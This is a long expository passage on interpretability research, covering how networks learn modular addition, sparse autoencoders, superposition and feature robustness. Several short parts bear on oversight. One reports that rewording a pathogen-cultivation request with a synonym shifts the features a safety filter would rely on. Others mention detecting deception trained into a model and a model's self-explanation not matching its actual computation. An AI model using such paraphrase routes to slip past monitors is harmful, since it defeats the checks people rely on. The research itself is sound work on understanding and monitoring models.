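- Replacing those 433 units with the simple combinations had no effect on accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five made it 70 per cent smaller.

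The last result is the strongest, because it shows that the network needs these frequencies and little else. In another test, the researchers removed the ten patterns from the signal that reaches the output. The error (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer) rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

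### Why the network generalised late

The network soon answered all its training sums correctly but got most new ones wrong. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could examine what had happened during the delay. They measured how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. Removing the frequencies should make the network fail on those sums if it was using them to add, but not if it had memorised the answers.

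They divided the training into three phases. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the circular method, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that the jump came late because the memorised answers, until they fade, add noise that drowns out the general method.

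The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising several thousand separate answers, so weight decay gradually pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. With enough training data, accuracy on the training sums and on new sums improved together, with no delay.

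A researcher who tested this network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples, even though most of the general method was already in its weights. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Small transformers also learn to multiply with a modulus, but for several years researchers could not find a simple method in them. The networks' activity seemed to involve almost every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it seemed that way because researchers had searched for waves across the numbers in their usual order, which is natural for addition but not for multiplication.

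With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 give a better order. Starting from 3⁰, they are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0, and then they repeat. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Because the powers repeat every 6 steps, 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

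When the researchers put the numbers in this order, the network's representation could be described with a few frequencies, and it was multiplying by adding on a circle. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the same arrangement mathematically for both tasks. The network's method was simple, but finding it required knowing a fact about multiplication. For a task whose mathematics nobody understands, a researcher could easily mistake a simple method for a complicated one.

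### Clocks and pizzas

The circular method requires multiplying one input's wave by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, because the proportions in which it mixes its inputs also depend on those inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add with a modulus of 59, one with ordinary attention and one with these proportions fixed. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two models added them differently.

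They called the method that Nanda and colleagues had described the clock. The transformer with fixed attention used another, which they called the pizza. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles, so the result lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, and the network works out the answer from the line, rather as if it were finding the right slice. The score for an answer c is

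|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock's score. The averaging method needs an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its total if that total is positive and 0 otherwise, so two units are enough to compute an absolute value. One passes on x when x is positive, and the other passes on −x when x is negative.

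The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both averages fall exactly at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With a modulus of 7 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. All the pairs below add up to 2, and the table shows the first factor in the formula, which is also the score of the right answer:

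| Sum | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 6 + 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

At the first frequency, 6 + 3 gives a weak signal, but the second makes up for it. The trained network relied on several circles in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues limited it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent. The ordinary transformer scored 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

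For each of the fixed-attention network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks whose attention ranged between fixed and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the attention became more flexible. The architecture therefore influenced which method the networks learned, even though all the networks they compared gave the same correct answers.

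Clocks and pizzas both arrange the numbers in circles, but only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly did so. Among those with two to four layers, the share was 12 per cent or less. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their explanation of the pizza was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed one step by listing a layer's outputs for every input, without explaining how the layer produces them.

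### One method or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same procedure, which is similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, certain sets of remainders determine a number. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8.

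A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't break down into smaller ones like this, but a wave can narrow down the answer in a similar way, because it is high for some possible answers and low for the rest. Together, waves of several frequencies leave one answer clearly highest. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search procedure but store their data differently.

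In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the total input to each hidden unit in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the supposed clock network had already added the angles by this stage, its activity should have formed a ring. Instead it formed a filled disc, like the pizza network's. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

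This is a serious correction to the original account of how the clock network gets from its inputs to its answer. It affects Nanda and colleagues' formula for the output scores less, because they tested that separately. It also does not account for all the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends only on the distance between the two numbers and values near 1 mean that the distance hardly matters, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Two networks can share a first step and still differ in later steps. The two papers that argue for a single method come from largely the same group, so they do not independently support each other.

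Whether two networks use the same method partly depends on how detailed the description of the method is. A description that fits both networks is useful for understanding what networks in general learn from this task, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires a more detailed one.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In the debate over clocks and pizzas, researchers compared different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has only one correct explanation. They used a task even simpler than addition, "exclusive or", in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It can be broken down in several ways, including these two:

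- Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first check succeeds.
- Check whether the first input is 1 without the second, check whether the second is 1 without the first, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

The two procedures always give the same answer but use different steps. For example, if both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first procedure and fail in the second.

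Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They tested two common ways of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what each of its units does. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly and, on average, about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to each circuit's units, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

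The other way is to start with a procedure and look for units that match its steps. To test a match, researchers replace the units' values with values from another input and check that the output changes as it would if the network followed the procedure. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation under the first approach. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

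These explanations are not identifiable, meaning the evidence does not single one out. The huge totals overstate the practical problem somewhat. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, and the test checked only whether a circuit worked by itself, not whether the network also depended on the parts left out. Nanda and colleagues' ablations tested both, so fewer rival explanations would have passed. But the second approach, which changed the network's internal values, still could not distinguish between two procedures.

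Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If the purpose is to predict or control what a network does, several explanations may serve equally well. One way to choose among them is to pick the smallest circuit, but the researchers doubt that having one fewer unit is a good reason to prefer an explanation.

A strict enough test can single out one small circuit in a given model, but the result does not necessarily carry over to another model that behaves almost identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five language models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random starting point. The models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The study searched each model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move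 information between positions, for the smallest set that met a fixed threshold. Exactly one pair met it in each of the five models, but GPT-2 small needed three heads. In the same study, 30 recurrent networks learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All were 100 per cent accurate, but the smallest circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

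Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that ablating part of a network can show that the part matters without showing what it computes. Later parts sometimes compensate for the missing one, so the measured effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

### Rules of thumb in language models

The networks so far each learned only one small task. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums its training text contains. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four such models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They asked whether the models use a general method, such as column addition, or just remember sums from their training text.

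The researchers used short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", that covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To find out which parts of a model mattered, they ran it on one problem but replaced the activity of a single part with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer to the first problem less likely, or the answer to the second more likely, the part was important.

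In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and hidden units in the second half of the model produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance. Only about 200 hidden units, or 1.5 per cent, were needed in each of those later layers.

Many of these units responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made all the answers in that range more likely. Other units responded to a property of just one of the numbers and passed that information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues compared each unit's activity with a list of such patterns and could classify 91 per cent of the most important units this way. They call the result a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that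 helps but isn't enough by itself.

As an invented example, a network could solve 226 − 68 with three such rules. One favours answers from 150 to 180, and another favours answers ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178. The third favours numbers that have a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of these only 158 does. No single rule gives the answer, and none involves borrowing from the next column.

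To check that the model relied on the rules, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units for one rule at a time. They tested the model on 100 sums that fitted the rule and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly with the units intact. Accuracy fell more on the sums that fitted the rule. This is good evidence that the rules have the specific effects their labels suggest, which an overall drop in accuracy would not have shown.

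A collection of rules may still be an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition in similar terms, with each wave narrowing down the answer, and they call it an algorithm. The more important difference may be that the waves in Nanda and colleagues' network apply to every pair of numbers, whereas a rule about results between 150 and 180 covers one small region. A model that depends on rules like that needs enough of them for every region, and it may have learned more for the kinds of sums that are common in its training text.

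The study also covers only sums that the models answered correctly, with numbers that each fit into a single token. In Llama 3 8B, that means numbers up to 1,000. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may work differently.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features (properties of the input that the model represents) because features are easier to interpret than individual units. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered individual prompts, including one that asked for 36 + 59.

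The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other found only the last digit, but exactly, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The researchers also asked the model how it had worked out the sum. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but its own method of adding, which no text describes, only had to produce correct answers.

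The mismatch is a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own calculations, at least when it gives the answer immediately. It does not show that the model was lying, since the model may have had no access to the two paths when it wrote the explanation. The trace may also be inaccurate because it comes from an approximate copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Nikankin and colleagues, who used a different method on different models, also found several partial constraints that together determine the answer.

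### Predicting errors and adding longer numbers

The account of the pizza method correctly predicted which sums a network would get wrong if it had only one circle left. The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a similar prediction. If the approximate path is off by more than five, the model should give an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens. For example, an estimate of 89 for 36 + 59 would lead to 85. Researchers could check this by collecting the model's mistakes or by changing the estimate inside the model.

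Using these accounts to extend a network is harder. A programmer can change a modulus from 113 to 127 in ordinary code by editing one number, but in Nanda and colleagues' network, the 113 is built into the position of every number on every circle and into the weights that score the answers. Changing the modulus would mean replacing nearly all of these positions and weights. Still, someone who knows the formula could calculate suitable new positions instead of training from scratch. In 2023, Andrey Gromov showed this was possible for a simpler kind of network by writing down a complete set of weights that solves modular addition.

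Neither account of language models explains how they add longer numbers. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a six-digit sum, which Llama 3 represents as several tokens. An estimate and a last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers, but they don't determine the middle digits of a longer sum.

Column addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same small step and carries a digit to the next column. Claude 3.5 Haiku described this method but did not use it. But if a model writes out the columns before it answers, each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next step, so it can then follow the method.

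## Looking for concepts inside a language model

Researchers who study how a network adds can check each step against school trigonometry, but nobody has a formula for what a language model should compute when it processes text about a bridge or refuses a request. To find the concepts involved, researchers have to search the model's activations without knowing what form those concepts will take.

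The simplest way to look for concepts is to examine one unit at a time. Barez and colleagues illustrate an easily interpreted unit with a hypothetical one that is highly active whenever the word "blue" comes up and near zero otherwise. Raising its value also makes the model more likely to mention blue things. But many units in language models respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Hinton's family-tree network also used distributed representations, but it only had to store two families, and he could still label several of its units.

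The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
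|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of those features' rows. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adds up the results.

| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
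| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, B and C wrongly read −0.5, but a threshold that sets negative readings to zero removes both errors. If A and B are active together, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both read 0.5. A reading of 0.5 for A could therefore mean that A is active alone at half strength, or at full strength alongside another feature. If all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same activations as if none were.

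These errors matter little if the features are rarely active. Suppose each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on only about 0.03 per cent of inputs. Giving A and B a unit each and leaving out C would fail whenever C is active, which is on 1 per cent of inputs, so overlap fails about a thirtieth as often. If each feature were active on half of inputs, both plans would fail on half of inputs and overlap would have no advantage. Most concepts are closer to the first case. For example, few sentences are about any particular bridge.

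The same arrangement is hard for a researcher to read because the first unit responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 in that unit could indicate either B or C.

Random directions overlap less in larger layers. In GPT-2 small, the activations at each position are a list of 768 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.036 (1/√768) instead of 0.5. However, the errors from these overlaps accumulate. With 100 unrelated features active at full strength, the error in reading another feature is typically about 0.36.

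Superposition is still a hypothesis about language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite a 2024 result showing that polysemantic units can appear even in a network with enough units for all its features. Some concepts also need more than one direction. The networks that learned modular addition, for example, placed numbers on circles, and each circle takes two coordinates.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

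A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model to pull overlapping features apart. If h is the list of activations at one place in the model, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are tables of weights, b_in and b_out are lists of constants, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. The list z is longer than h, often 4 to 16 times as long. Each entry in z is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W_out is that feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

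‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, scaled by λ. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number the same, so gradient descent could not use it. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_out at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the columns to compensate.

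The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths even in the easiest case. Suppose it has found the directions of A, B and C, and only A is active, with a strength of 1. If the autoencoder gives A a strength of z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, it gives A a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

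The problem is more serious when A and B are active together. If the autoencoder reports both at full strength, it reconstructs the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. But if it has a spare column, it could set that column to (0.5, 0.87), the sum of A and B, which also has length 1. This single feature reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only λ. The loss is therefore lower if the autoencoder treats "A and B together" as a concept of its own, and we cannot tell from the activations alone whether it is one.

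To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to doubts about the features

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. According to Barez and colleagues, this and related work recovered millions of features. Many responded to a single concept more consistently than individual units do. One of the best-known features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing some of the features changed the model's behaviour.

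Later studies found several problems, including that the features depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small autoencoder may have a single feature for both the financial and river senses of "bank", while a larger one has a separate feature for each. This split is helpful, but the larger autoencoder can also add less useful features, such as one that responds to the word "bank" in any context.

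A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fails to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. This happens because of the penalty on strength. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and each is active at strength 1. Reporting them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single direction that combines them has a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined direction loses nothing in reconstruction. But a researcher who uses the general feature to detect words starting with S will miss "short".

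Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can also find different features, and often fewer than half are the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10 to 50 per cent of the features are almost never active.

The features have also done badly on some practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Barez and colleagues cite other comparisons in which probes or similar methods did better at detecting and steering concepts. These methods require labelled examples of the concept, so they cannot discover one that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding such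 concepts, but a safety team that already knows what it is looking for has less reason to use them.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a model so that fewer of its units mix concepts, instead of separating the concepts after training. A 2022 attempt changed the units so that a very active one suppressed the others. More units then responded to a single concept, but the suppressed units still carried weak mixtures of concepts, which a later step in the network amplified.

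A more recent method forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, so each unit has few connections to trace and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. These networks also perform worse. Making them larger recovers some of the performance, but researchers have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training them takes much more computation.

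In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead limited the number of active units. They trained a language model on short children's stories. It has five layers, each with 8,192 hidden units, and at each position only the eight most active units in a layer can pass on a signal.

To measure readability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe the passages that most activated a unit, then use only that description to predict which of 20 other passages would activate it. Across 100 randomly chosen units, the predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score was 60.5 per cent for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and 66.7 per cent for one with the same number of units but no limit on how many could be active.

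The circuits were small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping just 11 hidden units and setting the rest to zero preserved 95 per cent of that probability, while removing only those 11 reduced the probability to about 20 per cent of its original value. One of the 11 units responded to hunger, and others made words for eating more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 units also preserved 95 per cent of the original probability. The median size was 12.

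The researchers knew which units this model used, so they could also check whether a sparse autoencoder would find them. They gave it the right number of features and allowed the right number to be active at once. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the closest match to each true direction scored 0.465 on average, so the autoencoder missed much of the structure even in favourable conditions. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.709 on the same layer.

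This network's 8,192 units per layer write their results into a space of only 256 dimensions, so their output directions must still overlap, even though each unit is readable. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer to copy a sparse one, each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse units.

Readability also required more units. They estimate that reducing the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many units in total to predict text equally well. That increase is practical if it holds for larger models, but they tested it only on a small network and simple stories.

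### Words that a model is ready to say

Another approach looks only for concepts that a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It picks out words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if none of them comes next. The researchers call the part of the activations that corresponds to these words the J-space.

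The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space plays a similar role. They found, for example, that once "France" was active there, the model could use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when the researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities, such as silently carrying out the steps of a reasoning task.

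These interventions are stronger evidence than a label based on passages that activate a feature, because they show that the model uses what the lens finds. But the J-space covers only a small part of the computation. The model could still write fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without it, so the lens does not explain how the model does those things. A method that reads out words will also miss any concept that people have no word for.

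The comparison with the brain is a separate claim. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey during the study, which changed partly in response. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits them with helping to develop the theory that inspired much of the work, so their commentary is well informed but not independent. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. The study is about which information a model can use and report, and its findings on that could be correct whether or not Claude has such experiences.

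### Does the explanation survive a paraphrase?

Features read from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder come from a stand-in for part of the model, and the stand-in may be inaccurate. Barez and colleagues give the example of an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every layer of one of the two main kinds with transcoders. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can add corrections that make the two match on a particular prompt, but those corrections are not part of the readable explanation.

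In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the features change when a sentence is reworded. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen described pathogen cultures. When they replaced a word with a synonym, the most active features described workplace culture. A safety system that relied on the features would have blocked the first request but allowed the second.

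They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the two sets share 10 features, for instance, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the average scores across layers for sparse autoencoders.

| Model | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
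| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.13 means that fewer than five of the 20 features stayed the same. This may reflect a real change in how GPT-2 processed the text rather than an error in the stand-in, because a single synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time. Some of the synonyms may also have altered the meaning of the text, because words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another.

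Tests like these can show that an explanation fails, but no number of them can rule out a worse paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a set. For each layer, they defined a region around the activations of the reworded sentences and looked for a number δ such that

|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for every coordinate i and every h in the region.

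A small δ guarantees that the autoencoder stays close to the model throughout the region. For the first layer of GPT-2, the proven bound was typically below 1. Rewording a sentence could change the model's own activations by about as much, so an error of that size may not be negligible. The bound was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so weak proofs don't fully explain the increase.

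The researchers then retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce the proven bound, which fell by about 90 per cent. The average number of active features fell by 81 per cent to 13.9. Even so, they could guarantee only that two or three of the original top 20 features would remain after rewording. Because the retrained autoencoder followed the model much more closely, they attribute most of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

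These results provide a way to measure one kind of interpretation failure and show that better training can reduce it. They do not prove that interpretation is impossible, despite the paper's title. The guarantee covers only one layer at a time, because the method does not yet scale to a whole model. It also covers only the accuracy of the reconstruction, so it would not reveal a wrong label on a feature.

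### What evidence would single out a concept?

The features in a sparse autoencoder come from patterns in recorded activations, much as the asthma rule came from patterns in hospital records. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to interpretability. They argue that researchers often use evidence from one level to support a claim at a higher one.

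If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, those activations are associated with refusal, but something earlier in the model could be causing both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal or that it will work the same way on a new kind of prompt. A further, counterfactual question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.

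By this standard, a sparse autoencoder finds directions that can be used to reconstruct the activations, but this does not establish that they are the model's own concepts. We can use a feature's label to predict when the feature will be active, but the label does not show what the feature does. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which automatic labelling gave high scores even to random structure.

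They think researchers can still find unique concepts, but they need the right data or assumptions. One method they describe trains on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. In the example with three features, an input with A and B active has activations of (0.5, 0.87), and an input with only B active has activations of (−0.5, 0.87). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1, 0), the direction of A, which recordings of A and B together could not reveal. No such pair would exist if A and B always changed together. For example, a writer's sentiment may always change with the topic, and the method would then find only a mixture of the two.

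Unlike the doctors in the pneumonia project, researchers can change any activation in a language model and run the same prompt again. It is harder to know which changes to make and whether the results will hold for other prompts. Barez and colleagues report that the directions researchers use to steer a model's behaviour often work less well on related tasks, the kind of failure Joshi and colleagues warn about. Researchers may still reasonably use a direction that works without proving that it is unique, as long as their tests cover the situations in which the model will run.

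Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that better tuning will not make sparse autoencoders settle on a unique set of features, because the loss depends only on the activations at one layer and not on how earlier layers produced them or how later layers will use them. They instead treat the layers as successive moments in time and look for quantities that change from one layer to the next by a fixed linear rule. The rule's characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, describe how patterns grow, shrink or rotate, and do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Under their assumptions, they prove that the error in estimating the eigenvalues falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. In Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the three models they tested, the error fell at almost exactly this rate.

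But the eigenvalues are not concepts that a person can read. The patterns associated with them were worse than a standard statistical method at predicting the effects of disabling parts of a model. A test based on the eigenvalues also classified two copies of the same design as different, although they differed only in their random seeds. Dhor and Chen conclude that what researchers can identify uniquely is not the same as what they can read. This is well supported for their own method, but it does not rule out another method whose results are both unique and readable.

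### What better tools could fix

Some of these difficulties would remain even with perfect tools. If a layer stores more features than it has units, the features have to share units and can interfere. In the two-unit layer, the activations are the same when A, B and C are all active as when none is, so no method can tell the two cases apart from that layer alone. Changing the network can reduce this interference, as the sparse networks do, but the network then has to be larger or perform less well.

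Shrinkage and absorption come from the penalty on feature strength, and other training methods can reduce them. Inactive features depend largely on tuning. Features vary across random seeds partly because overlap allows several sets of features to explain the same activations, and partly because the usual loss gives researchers too little basis for choosing one. Data in which concepts vary separately would help, without any change to the model.

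Barez and colleagues regard most of the field's limitations as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. For now, they recommend treating the output of a sparse autoencoder as one approximate description among several. Before claiming that a feature stands for a concept, a researcher should check whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Even careful work may need revision. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A different group called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete.

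In their survey, Barez and colleagues mainly examine whether understanding a model makes it safer, which they say is widely assumed but largely untested. They cite a 2026 study in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that saw only its transcripts. But researchers have also used activations to detect deceptive behaviour that had been deliberately trained into a model and that standard tests of its answers had missed. Barez and colleagues recommend using interpretability alongside other safety measures, because finding no sign of deception in the part of a model someone has examined is little evidence that the rest has none.

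Overlap also makes editing a feature risky, even when someone has read it correctly. Suppose an engineer tries to remove A from the two-unit layer by subtracting its direction, (1, 0), from every input's activations. This works when A is the only active feature. When no feature is active, the subtraction leaves (−1, 0), and B and C both read 0.5.

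## Changing a fact in a trained network

Suppose a program stores a family tree as written facts, along with two rules:

- If X is a parent of Y, then Y is a child of X.
- If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

The program already contains the fact that Ben is a parent of Clara. If someone adds the line "Anna is a parent of Ben", the program can immediately infer that Ben is Anna's child and that Anna is Clara's grandparent. Deleting the line removes both conclusions and leaves every other fact unchanged.

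A neural network's facts share the same weights, so changing those weights to teach it a new fact may damage facts that should have stayed the same, or fail to update facts that follow from the new one. Researchers have found both problems.

### Learning the twos and forgetting the ones

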